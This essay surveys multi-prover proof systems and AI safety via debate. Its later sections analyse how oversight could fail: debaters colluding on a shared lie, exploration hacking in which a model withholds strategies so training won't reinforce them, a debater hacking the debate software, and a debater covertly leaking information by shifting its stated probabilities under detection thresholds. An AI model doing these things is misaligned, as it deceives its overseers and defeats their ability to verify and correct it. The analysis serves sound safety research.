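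Thousands of repetitions are too many for a practical system. In *Verifiable computation using multiple provers*, Blumberg, Thaler and colleagues (2014) designed a single-run protocol for checking work done by cloud computers, and built a system called Clover on it. The verifier conducts a sum-check with the first prover, as in the 1990 proof. Before it queries the second prover, it combines the table entries it needs into a claim about a single point. It then asks the second prover for the values on a whole plane through that point, without revealing where on the plane the point is. The verifier therefore always compares the answer that matters, whereas in the simple two-prover simulation it usually misses a single lie. With 300-bit numbers, the soundness error is below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million, for any computation with fewer than 2⁴⁰ elementary steps.

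Proving is slower when neither prover is assumed to be honest. Blumberg and colleagues mention a system that assumes at least one of two provers is honest and, for some computations, makes the prover's work only about eight times slower. They say their own protocol, which doesn't make that assumption, can't match this.

### ResCertify

Czerner and colleagues applied the two-prover method to logic in November 2026 with a protocol called ResCertify. It checks the output of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. If the solver finds one, anyone can check it quickly. If the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning nothing makes it true, the solver needs to supply a proof.

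One common kind of proof uses a rule called resolution. From "a or b" and "not a or c", the rule derives "b or c", because b must hold if a is false and c must hold if a is true. The formula is a list of such clauses, and the proof adds new clauses until it reaches an empty one, which is a contradiction. The proof can be exponentially longer than the formula, so a verifier with limited time may not even be able to download it.

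Unsatisfiability is well within PSPACE, so a single prover would be enough in principle. But the original single-prover protocol makes the prover work through essentially every combination of true and false values, of which there are 2²⁵⁰ for a formula with 250 variables. An earlier single-prover protocol by Czerner and three co-authors is more practical, but it handles only proofs from an older procedure that tends to produce much longer ones. With a second prover, ResCertify can check any resolution proof, and the provers' work grows with the length of the proof the solver has already found. Isolation here reduces the provers' work rather than letting the verifier check harder claims.

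ResCertify encodes the proof as three multilinear polynomials. One lists the clauses, and the other two give, for each derived clause, the positions of the two earlier clauses it came from. The protocol then runs two tests, which correspond to the two in the 1990 proof. The multilinearity test checks that the polynomials have the right form. The zero test uses a version of the sum-check protocol to check that they describe a valid proof, meaning that the list begins with the original formula and reaches the empty clause, and that each new clause follows from two earlier ones, which rules out circular reasoning.

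Czerner and colleagues describe both parts in terms of a prover, which is allowed to remember earlier questions, and an oracle, which is not. In the table, n is the number of variables in the formula.

| | Multilinearity test | Zero test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the oracle | proportional to n | 3 |
| Time to answer all questions | proportional to n × length of the proof | proportional to length of the proof |
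| Verifier's time | proportional to n | proportional to length of the formula, plus the logarithm of the proof's length |
| Chance of missing a fault | at most 1/2, lower with repetition | tiny, if the calculations use large enough numbers |

The verifier's time grows with the logarithm of the proof's length, so doubling the proof adds only a constant amount of time. A conventional checker would have to read twice as much.

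Czerner and colleagues tested the method on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, mostly from a standard collection. Sixteen formulas timed out after one hour. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, a conventional program that reads the whole proof, and the advantage grew quickly with size. The prover also sent about 1,000 times less data than the full proof contained. The team extrapolates that the verifier could check in one second a proof that would take tracecheck about 40 hours, but calls this speculative.

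The prover took about 150 times as long to answer the verifier's questions as the solver picosat had taken to find the proof. This overhead limited the experiments to formulas that were small compared with those in annual solver competitions. The comparison also used older tools, chosen because their output is close to plain resolution. Czerner and colleagues sketch how to extend the method to a more compact proof format, but it cannot yet handle another, called DRAT.

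Their program includes the zero test but omits the multilinearity test, so it assumes that the prover answers the three oracle questions from fixed multilinear polynomials. The experiments therefore measure the resources the zero test uses, but don't test the program against a prover that breaks this assumption. Such a prover could answer each question with whatever value it had already claimed, and the final comparison would always succeed. Czerner and colleagues defend the omission for cases in which the solver's code is public. A user might then trust the solver to produce something in the format of a resolution proof, while still doubting that the proof is correct.

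### Safety without security

With the multilinearity test, the verifier would no longer need to trust the format, but it would still have to trust that the provers are isolated, which it can't check. This is why Czerner and colleagues warn that multi-prover protocols provide safety but not security. Safety usually means protection against accidents, and security means protection against an opponent.

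The protocols are well suited to catching accidental errors. Suppose a cloud company runs the same faulty program on two identical machines. Both give the same wrong result, so a customer who only compares the results will accept it. A two-prover protocol will almost certainly reject it, because agreeing on a wrong result doesn't help the machines answer the verifier's random questions, and an ordinary bug is unlikely to send one machine's questions to the other. Blumberg and colleagues give this kind of shared failure as a reason to study two-prover systems, since running a computation on several machines normally protects a customer only if at least one of them works correctly.

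An opponent who controls both machines can connect them, and the verifier would see nothing unusual in the answers. A verifier that owned the machines could disconnect them, but ResCertify is meant for a verifier too weak to store the proof, let alone host the provers. Such a verifier has to rely on someone else to stop the provers from communicating.

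## The 1988 model that trusts one prover

A verifier who can't keep the provers apart can instead rely on at least one of them telling the truth. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990), in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, worked out what a verifier can check under this assumption. They presented the work at a conference in 1988 and credit that year's two-prover paper, which relied on isolation, as their inspiration.

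Their first version has one prover, whom the verifier trusts completely, but the two communicate over an unreliable line. An adversary with unlimited computing power can block or rewrite messages, though a fair share of them arrive unaltered. Suppose each answer independently has a one in ten chance of getting through unaltered. If the verifier asks the same question 100 times, the chance of never receiving the true answer is only about one in 38,000. The hard part is telling the true answer from the false ones.

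In the second version, the multi-oracle model, the lines are reliable but some of the provers are not. Feige and colleagues call the provers oracles, although they can adapt their answers, unlike a fixed table. At least one prover is truthful and at least one cheats, but the verifier doesn't know which. If fewer than half cheated, the verifier could go with the majority, so the interesting cases are those in which at least half cheat, and perhaps all but one.

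### Two lawyers and a judge

Feige and colleagues compare the model to a court. Two lawyers know every detail of a case, and the judge has little time to learn it. One lawyer wants to make the facts clear because their client will win if the judge gets them right, while the other lawyer's client will win only if the judge gets them wrong. The judge has to use what the lawyers know without knowing which of them to believe.

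The judge's only protection is that the lawyers want different things. If both secretly worked for the same client, they would tell the same story, and the judge would have no reason to doubt it.

Claims in NP are easy for the verifier, which asks every prover for a solution and checks whatever arrives. A valid solution shows that the claim is true. If no valid solution arrives, the verifier can conclude that none exists, because the honest prover would have sent it. If all the provers cheat, they can get a true claim rejected by withholding the solution, but they can't get a false one accepted, since there is no valid solution to send. On harder problems, they can also get false claims accepted.

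### Playing out a disagreement

The harder problems are questions about games. Two players, White and Black, take turns, White moves first, and the game ends after a polynomial number of moves. The verifier wants to know who can force a win. One can rewrite any question in PSPACE as a question of this kind. With two provers, the protocol is:

1. The verifier shows both provers the opening position and asks who wins. If they agree, it takes their answer and stops.
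2. If they disagree, it asks the prover who named White for a move.
3. It shows the new position to the prover who named Black and asks for a reply.
4. The provers continue in turn until the game ends or one of them fails to supply a move. The verifier takes the winner's answer.

For example, suppose the game starts with ten stones. Each player takes one, two or three stones in turn, and whoever takes the last one wins. White can force a win by always leaving a multiple of four, which is possible whatever Black takes. The truthful prover names White and the cheat names Black. White takes two stones, leaving eight, and Black takes three, leaving five. White takes one, leaving four, and Black takes two. White takes the last two and wins.

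The verifier only checks that each move is legal and who wins, so it doesn't need this trick. It doesn't need to toss coins either, because the truthful prover can beat any opponent, even one that can predict the verifier's questions.

### When both provers lie

Now suppose that both provers lie and say Black wins. The first step of Feige and colleagues' protocol ends with "If their answers agree V stops", where V is the verifier, so the verifier always stops with the wrong answer before anyone has taken a stone. Isolating the provers wouldn't help, because they only have to agree on one word beforehand.

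Making the provers play even when they agree, with one assigned to each side, would not prevent this, because the prover playing White could lose on purpose. It takes one stone, leaving nine, and its partner takes one, leaving eight, after which Black can force a win. The verifier sees a complete and legal game that Black wins, but the result of a game is evidence about the opening position only if the loser was trying to win.

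The 1988 model excludes this case by assumption. Kosoy's game example for AI debate has the same limit.

### One truthful prover among many

The protocol extends easily to n provers if the verifier can address each one separately. The verifier asks them all who wins. Whenever two disagree, it has them play each other and discards the loser. The truthful prover never loses, because it names the side that can win and plays it perfectly. After at most n − 1 games, the remaining provers all agree and the truthful one is among them. The verifier therefore gets the right answer even when one truthful prover faces 99 cheats who coordinate throughout.

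Messages on a broadcast network are unsigned, so the verifier can't tell which prover sent each one. A cheating prover can then name the right winner and discredit that answer by playing badly. If the verifier discards some of the suggested moves, it may discard the truthful prover's. If it follows every suggestion from ten provers for 20 moves, it reaches 10²⁰ positions.

Feige and colleagues solved this by keeping the positions in a table with at most n rows and n columns. Suppose that White can win and it is White's turn:

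1. Each prover who says White can win picks a column and sends a White move for every position in it. The positions after these moves form one row of a new table.
2. The truthful prover's row contains only positions that White is winning.
3. On Black's turn, a prover must again choose a whole column. Every column crosses the truthful prover's row, so every reply includes a position that Black has already lost.
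4. These lost positions line up in a single column of the next table, and the truthful prover picks that column for White's next moves.

If all n provers send moves, the verifier stops and declares that the side to move wins. If none do, it stops and declares that the side to move loses. The truthful prover sends a move when the side to move is winning and stays silent when it is losing, so both verdicts are correct. If every prover cheats, they can make the verifier stop at the opening position with the wrong answer by all sending moves or all staying silent.

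### Why overhearing does no harm

In the two-prover game, the verifier passes each prover's moves to the other. This is safe because the verifier relies on the truthful prover to expose lies, rather than on catching mismatched answers as in a multi-prover proof. Cheating provers can't avoid exposure by sharing information; they would have to corrupt the truthful prover or cut it off from the verifier.

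Feige and colleagues proved that if the adversary always sees the truthful prover's message before choosing its own, the verifier can't check any claim outside PSPACE, even with private coin tosses. Since the provers hear every message, each one's best next message depends only on the conversation so far. A computer can therefore explore the possible conversations one branch at a time, using only polynomial memory. Together with the broadcast protocol, this shows that the verifier in this model can check exactly the claims in PSPACE. In 1988, nobody knew that a verifier who tosses coins could check the same claims with a single untrusted prover.

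The order of the messages matters. If the truthful prover could always hear the adversary first, the verifier could settle any question with one bit from each. The truthful prover would choose its bit so that the two bits differed if the claim was true and matched if it was false. The verifier could then tell whether the claim was true by comparing the bits, without knowing which prover had sent which.

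### Rivals questioned in private

The PSPACE limit doesn't apply if the verifier talks to each prover privately. Feige and colleagues left open whether the verifier could then check claims not known to be in PSPACE.

According to Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian later showed that private questioning still gives only PSPACE in a single round but gives EXP in polynomially many rounds. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. It contains PSPACE and lies inside NEXP. Gutoski (2005), in *Short Quantum Games*, attributes the upper limit of EXP to a 1992 algorithm by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo for games in which players have hidden information. Feige and Kilian reached that limit with algebraic methods related to those behind IP = PSPACE.

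| | Provers hear everything | Provers can't overhear each other |
|---|---|---|
| All may lie | PSPACE | NEXP |
| One is honest | PSPACE, if the adversary hears the honest prover first | EXP |

Isolation thus lets the verifier check more claims, whether or not one prover is honest. Isolated provers who may all be lying can prove at least as much as rivals questioned in private, one of whom is honest, because NEXP contains EXP. But an honest rival also lets the verifier find out that a claim is false, and some false claims of the kind NEXP covers may have no multi-prover proof that they are false.

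A prover can know another prover's strategy without knowing which questions it was asked. *Alternation in Interaction* (Kiwi, Lund and colleagues, 1995) describes a voter who talks privately to a Democrat and to a Republican who has stolen the Democrat's briefing book. The Republican knows how the Democrat would answer any question, but not which question the voter asked. In the paper's protocol, the Democrat claims that two isolated provers could convince a verifier. The voter asks the Democrat how one of those provers would answer the question sent to it, then asks the Republican how the Democrat would have answered both provers' questions.

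If the claim is false, an honest Republican reports the Democrat's answers correctly, and they usually fail the check. If it is true, the Republican has to misreport at least one answer, and it gets caught at least half the time because it doesn't know which answer the voter has already heard. Kiwi and colleagues show that a version of this protocol handles every problem in NEXP in one round. The voter benefits from the Republican knowing the Democrat's answers, but if the Republican also knew which question the Democrat had been asked, it could report that answer correctly and lie about the other. The protocol also requires the Democrat to fix its answers in advance. In a small-scale version of the model, letting the provers answer at random reduces the problems it can handle from NP to those the verifier could solve alone.

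Feige and colleagues also suggested combining honesty with isolation to keep secrets. In their example, a defendant's alibi is that he spent the night of the murder with the judge's wife, and his lawyer must prove the alibi without revealing it. Their zero-knowledge protocols for PSPACE assume that secure encryption exists. Feige and colleagues could drop that assumption for claims in NP and their negations by using at least two truthful provers who share a random string and can't communicate.

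### What an honest opponent saves

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) showed that the verifier doesn't even need to follow the whole argument. In the paper's example, a voter is too busy to watch a debate between two candidates. The candidates write their moves in an error-correcting code, and the one arguing for the claim ends with a proof that a full reading would favour the claim. The voter can then judge any question in PSPACE by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of the debate, however long it is. The method still depends on the candidate who is right playing well.

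The same four researchers later replaced the candidate arguing against the claim with one who makes random moves. Feigenbaum reports in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998) that the voter can still judge every question in PSPACE from a fixed number of bits. The remaining candidate may lie, so the voter needs to trust only the random moves.

An honest opponent can still make checking much simpler. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) gives a protocol for adding up 2ᵈ terms, the same kind of task that the sum-check protocol handles. One prover states the total and the totals of the two halves. The other prover points to a half whose total is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until they reach a single term, which the verifier looks up.

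Suppose a liar claims that the terms 0, 1, 1 and 3 add up to 6, when they add up to 5. The liar might give 1 for the first half and 5 for the second. An honest opponent points to the second half, the liar splits 5 into 1 and 4, and the opponent points to the 4. The verifier looks up that term, finds a 3 and rejects. With an honest opponent, the verifier always catches the liar, without using polynomials or random numbers. But if the opponent colludes with the liar, it raises no objection and the verifier accepts 6. The sum-check protocol needs no opponent, but it leaves a small chance that the verifier accepts a false sum.

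Canetti and colleagues use their protocol to help choose the more accurate of two AI models. The models might predict how proteins interact, for example, and checking a single prediction may take an expensive experiment. If one prover is honest, the verifier needs to look up only one true answer itself, although the provers may need exponential time.

They add that provers with opposing goals often seem to give the same guarantee even if neither is honest by nature. Large rewards for exposing the other prover's errors, and harsh penalties for making errors, can make honesty the best policy. One protocol of this type is already in commercial use. But incentives protect the verifier only if each prover gains more by exposing the other than by sharing the proceeds of a joint lie.

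All the provers may be wrong together even if they don't plan to collude. *Verde* (2025) describes a system in which several companies can train the same machine-learning model and a referee settles any disagreement about the result. The system relies on at least one honest trainer. To make that likely, the paper recommends a large pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, such as those caused by renting the same data centre.

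## AI debate and its honest debater

The 1988 model of two lawyers and a judge assumed that one prover was truthful. In AI debate, a developer tries to train a model to be truthful by rewarding it for winning arguments under rules meant to make honesty the best way to win.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this for tasks that are too hard for people to judge unaided. A person who can't program a robot to do a backflip can still recognise one, and can train the robot by rewarding good attempts. But the same person may miss a subtle flaw in a long plan. A second model could point out the flaw, though it might be wrong or lying, so the first model needs a chance to reply, and so on. The game has four rules:

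1. Two debaters see the same question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge, who acts as the verifier, reads the debate and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Both debaters can be copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself, as the program AlphaZero did with chess and Go. Using copies keeps the debaters equally strong. Otherwise, the stronger one might tell lies that the weaker one couldn't refute.

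Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, but if each debater made its best reply at every turn, that line shows how the full argument would end. If Bob had known about the express service and kept quiet, the judge would have wrongly ruled out Bali.

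The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test for each kind of question.

### What optimal play can decide

To work out how far debate could reach, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. Suppose Alice argues that a claim q is true and Bob argues that it is false. If only Alice speaks, she can win exactly when there is a statement x for which H(q, x) = 1. This covers the problems in NP. If Bob can reply, Alice needs a statement that holds up against every reply. With more turns, she can force a win exactly when

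∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Here ∃ ("there is") applies to Alice's statements and ∀ ("for all") applies to Bob's. One can write any problem in PSPACE in this form with a polynomial number of turns, so debate with optimal play can decide all of them, as could the 1988 protocol in which the provers hear everything. But the result can be wrong if one player loses on purpose, as in the game with ten stones.

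Irving and colleagues also tested a small version of debate with images of handwritten digits, using a program that saw only a few pixels of each image as the judge. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge chose the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, it chose the right digit 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The researchers assigned one debater to be honest in every game, so the results show that honesty had an advantage over lying but don't cover games between two liars.

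### Debaters who cooperate

Debate doesn't need isolation. Irving and colleagues even suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers inside a neural network as it works. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. In a multi-prover proof, the same access would let each prover see the other's questions, which would ruin the soundness.

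The zero-sum reward in debate is supposed to prevent the debaters from cooperating. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but decided that this would make the game worse. The judge has no independent test of honesty, so the debaters could collude on consistent but false statements.

Irving and colleagues also considered debaters who remember earlier debates. In many repeated games, players can do well by trading favours, for example by taking turns to win. Irving and colleagues argue that memory doesn't change optimal play in debate, because in a zero-sum game the two players have no joint profit to share.

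A capable debater might get around this logic by hacking the software that runs the debate so that both debaters win forever. Irving and colleagues answer that the other debater could win by reporting the attempt. This works only if that debater prefers an ordinary win to both of them winning forever, and they say they are somewhat uneasy about relying on this.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The PSPACE result allows the debaters unlimited computing power, and an honest debater might need exponential time to find its winning moves. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with no such limit. The verifier does much less work than the debaters and consults human judgement only a few times.

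Their completeness and soundness conditions have the same form as Chiesa and colleagues' conditions for debate, with A arguing for the claim and B against it. An honest A gets a true claim accepted with probability at least c against any opponent B′. An honest B limits the probability that a false claim is accepted to at most s against any opponent A′, where c > 1/2 > s. Each condition assumes that one debater is honest, so again neither covers a debate between A′ and B′.

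Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the main protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn and asks A to review the published studies. Some steps need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. At each of these, A states the probability that a person would answer yes, and a random number that both debaters help to choose settles the answer. B can stop the debate at any step it thinks A got wrong. The verifier then asks people about that step alone, and A wins if its probability was close enough. If B never stops the debate, the verifier accepts A's final answer.

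With one honest debater, the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repetition widens this gap. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the review, as long as small changes in people's judgements have only a limited effect on the result.

Suppose that the claim is false and both debaters want the verifier to accept it. At the last step, A gives "yes" a probability of 1, so the random number makes no difference, and B stays silent. The verifier then accepts every time, without consulting anyone.

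Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using the trained models in much the same way. During training, people judge the disputed steps. Afterwards, the models still debate, but nobody judges. The user trusts A's answer unless B points out a flaw, so the only evidence the user has is that B has not pointed one out.

### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate requires A to write out its whole argument, which may be too long to be practical. In a shorter kind of debate, the debaters break a claim into parts, pick one to argue about, break that into parts, and so on. But a liar can break an easy question into parts that are very hard to check, a trick called an obfuscated argument.

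For example, let N be the product of two huge prime numbers. Alice claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that N isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of Alice's statements about the ranges is false. But there is no known fast way to find the factors, so he can't tell which one to challenge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob express this uncertainty. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She scores points if she is right, judged against the probability implied by Bob's next set of estimates or, in the last round, against the human judge's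 decision. If one of 100 ranges contains a factor and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each statement a 1% chance of being false, and Alice can't find a large error to exploit.

The protocol needs an argument that is stable as well as one whose parts Alice can answer. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability e of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρe. With d rounds after the opening one, the guarantees are:

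Completeness means that if Alice can find such an argument for nearly all questions, then there is an honest A such that, for every B′, A's expected score on nearly all questions is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

Soundness: for every A′ there is a B such that the average score of A′ is at most Pr[A′ answers correctly]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Here η is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. The soundness condition doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may cause the protocol to reject a true claim but doesn't help a liar. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The corrected version appeared in July 2026.

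This soundness condition is weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate, where a single honest B works against every opponent. Here, B may depend on A′, and the proof constructs a suitable Bob for each Alice. This arrangement is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower makes the best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, when suitable arguments are available, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. The theorem applies to a trained pair only if Bob's strategy is close to the best response.

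They suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average score whether training has succeeded. This test is unreliable if Bob cooperates with Alice. Suppose Alice gives a false answer and Bob says he is certain it is right. The rules give Alice 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points for that initial agreement. If she then says in every round that Bob's probabilities are about right, her score doesn't change. She ends with exactly the minimum score that the completeness condition guarantees an honest prover. Bob could have scored higher by giving an honest estimate, but Alice's score doesn't show that he chose not to.

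### An honest opponent with fixed instructions

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a topic support some assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If the overall claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob then picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking a false statement. Alice must then defend that statement by breaking it into parts, and the process repeats until a person can judge the part that remains.

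If Alice had said that only 50 papers supported the assumption, one false statement could have overturned the majority, and checking one at random might have caught it only 2% of the time. The protocol therefore sets a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its parts. If Bob shows that Alice's argument exceeds the limit, she loses immediately.

Within the limit, if a claim is false, Bob's random choice picks a false part of it with probability at least 1/ρ. After d rounds, Alice is caught with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/64 per debate, so her chance of escaping 293 independent debates is below 1%. If every statement had 99 parts, a full check would cover about 970,000 bottom-level statements. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle needs at least on the order of ρᵈ queries on such arguments, so nobody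 can do much better without a different assumption.

The result also restores the stronger kind of guarantee. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question instead of on average. But catching a false claim still requires an honest Bob. If Bob wants Alice's lie to succeed, he can always pick a paper that she described truthfully, and the human judge will find nothing wrong.

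In this protocol, however, an honest Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's statements are false. He only has to calculate some probabilities from the structure of her argument and pick a part of it at random. In their proof that the protocol is close to optimal, Li and colleagues treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker. A verifier with enough computing power could apparently do Bob's job with an ordinary program. The protocol would then catch a lying Alice without an honest debater, though only for arguments that can withstand a fair number of errors.

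### Does it matter if both debaters lie?

The main objection to relying on debate is that it gives the judge no guarantee if the debaters lie together. In *Writeup*, a 2020 account of experiments at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues considered this case when they wrote instructions for judges. Human debaters argued about tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one.

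The judge is instructed to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A debater caught lying should therefore lose, and the judge can take as true any claim that both debaters accept. This makes judging easier, because spotting a lie is often simpler than weighing two complicated arguments. But if both debaters are lying, the judge will accept whatever they agree on.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be false, but argue that the judge's behaviour in that case doesn't really matter, "because it doesn't change the optimal play".

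A simplified game shows why this might be right. Suppose that there is one true answer and one false one, that an honest debater always beats a liar, and that debaters who agree tie. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. Let b be any extra value that each debater places on getting the false answer accepted. Each cell gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's.

| | Bob is honest | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
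| Alice is honest | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Alice lies | −1, 1 | b, b |

If b = 0, Alice and Bob each do better by being honest, whatever the other does. Two liars wouldn't both keep lying if they played well, since either could gain a point by exposing the other. Barnes and colleagues are right about this game.

But the developer only controls the points for winning and losing, and can't guarantee that b = 0. If b is greater than 1, neither liar gains by exposing the other, so lying together is also an equilibrium. If b is between 0 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each liar gains by exposing the other but both do better if they both lie than if they are both honest. Players who meet repeatedly in such a game can keep cooperating by punishing anyone who defects. Irving and colleagues' argument about repeated debates doesn't rule out this cooperation, because the game is no longer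 zero-sum.

Even if b = 0, training may not lead to optimal play. Two liars who agree get the same scores as two honest debaters. If neither ever tries exposing the other, the scores give them no reason to change. Irving and colleagues describe another failure, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them then starts lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but not always.

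The reply from optimal play therefore makes the guarantee depend on training rather than on the protocol. Barnes and colleagues say they haven't fully worked out how their assumption affects machine learning. The soundness of a multi-prover proof, by contrast, doesn't depend on how the isolated provers came to behave as they do. Irving and colleagues suggest that after training, one could skip the debate and use a model's opening answer, but nothing at that stage would reveal whether training had produced two liars.

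### What the training would have to achieve

Developers have already used training similar to debate on a large scale. Li and colleagues mention a system for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism. To rely on debate for safety, a developer would also need evidence that the models were debating as well as they could.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what that evidence might look like. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The argument has four main claims:

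1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause a disaster.

Barnes and colleagues' reply leaves the first claim still to be shown. A developer can see when scores stop improving, but this only shows that the debaters have settled on some strategies. Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. Examples would be a debater that never uses a good counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn of it, or two liars who never expose each other.

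Buhl and colleagues say their focus on exploration hacking is mostly a hunch, and they don't yet know how to rule it out. One idea is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further to beat her. If her score hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing well. The extra training could stop the two from lying together if it makes Bob try exposing Alice. But if Bob keeps holding back, her score stays high and the test is falsely reassuring.

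The rest of the plan limits the damage from errors. The agent works in an offline data centre, which its developers reset after each run, and they keep training it on debates about its answers and actions. Before using one of the agent's research papers, they hold several debates about it and accept it only if it passes every one. Repetition helps against random errors, but not against debaters who have settled on the same lie and never object. In a multi-prover proof, by contrast, lying provers risk being caught in every run.

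Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from building up a plan over several runs. Buhl and colleagues note that separate runs might still coordinate without communicating, because the same underlying system produces them all. In a multi-prover proof, this would count as a pre-agreed strategy, which isolation doesn't prevent either.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They also limit it to settings where a few mistakes can do only limited harm, and they doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems would qualify.

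### What else an honest debate can convey

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use the debate for another purpose even if training succeeds, the opponent is honest and the judge reaches the right verdict. In the paper's example, the judge must decide whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater proves that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance. Nobody asked about the owner, so the opponent has no reason to challenge that suggestion.

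Holland and colleagues work out how much a debater could reveal in this way in the doubly-efficient protocol. The debater knows whether a hidden fact is true. At each step, it raises its stated probability by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and lowers it by Δ if the fact is false. If Δ is below 1/(16D), an honest opponent almost never has grounds to object, and the debater's chance of winning barely changes. D is at least 150, and is larger if the result is more sensitive to individual judgements. Over T steps, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it reaches a fixed share of the total information about the fact.

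With D = 150, Δ must be below 1/2,400. Up to constant factors, the debater would need nearly six million steps to reveal most of what it could. So this method is slow, though the protocol is meant for very long computations.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over the last W steps. A debater who keeps shifting its probabilities by at least 1/(D√W) then wins with probability at most 1/150, while a debater who reports them unshifted still wins a true claim with probability at least 3/5. W must be more than 256 to catch shifts that were safe under the old rule, and a longer window means more work for the verifier. The new rule catches steady shifts in one direction, but it doesn't stop a debater from choosing which true evidence to present, as in the bridge example.

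## Claims that rest on human judgement, and cross-examination

A multi-prover proof protects the verifier even if every prover lies, while a debate gives no protection if both debaters do. Researchers who want to oversee AI systems have still put a lot of work into debate, partly because provers are hard to isolate. Another reason is that the proof that MIP = NEXP applies to claims that one can write out in full as mathematics, and many claims that matter in AI oversight depend on what people would say, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. The proof involves rewriting the claim as a polynomial, and a verifier can't do that with human judgement, although it can ask people questions.

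### Questions that nobody can put to a judge

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle. The verifier queries it by asking people. The debaters can query it too, and their access represents a well-trained model's ability to predict people's answers. A theorem about proofs relativises if it stays true when every party can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle's answers.

Neither MIP = NEXP nor IP = PSPACE relativises. Both proofs rely on the sum-check protocol, which ends with evaluating a polynomial at random numbers. If h(x, y) = x + y + xy, the verifier can easily calculate that h(7, 12) = 103. But suppose that x and y form the label of a study, and that h(x, y) is 1 if a reviewer would find a flaw in it and 0 otherwise. The reviewer can judge the studies labelled (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), but there is no study (7, 12). The multilinear extension gives h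 a value there, but the verifier can calculate it only from the reviewer's opinion of every study. With 20-bit labels, someone would have to judge about a million studies, which is the work the protocol was supposed to save.

Isolated provers could supply a table of the missing values, and the verifier could test that the table is multilinear. The verifier would also need to know that the table matches the reviewer's opinions on all the real studies. If one opinion in a million is wrong, a few random checks of real studies will almost certainly miss it. The error would affect most of the other points in the table, but the verifier has no correct values to compare them with.

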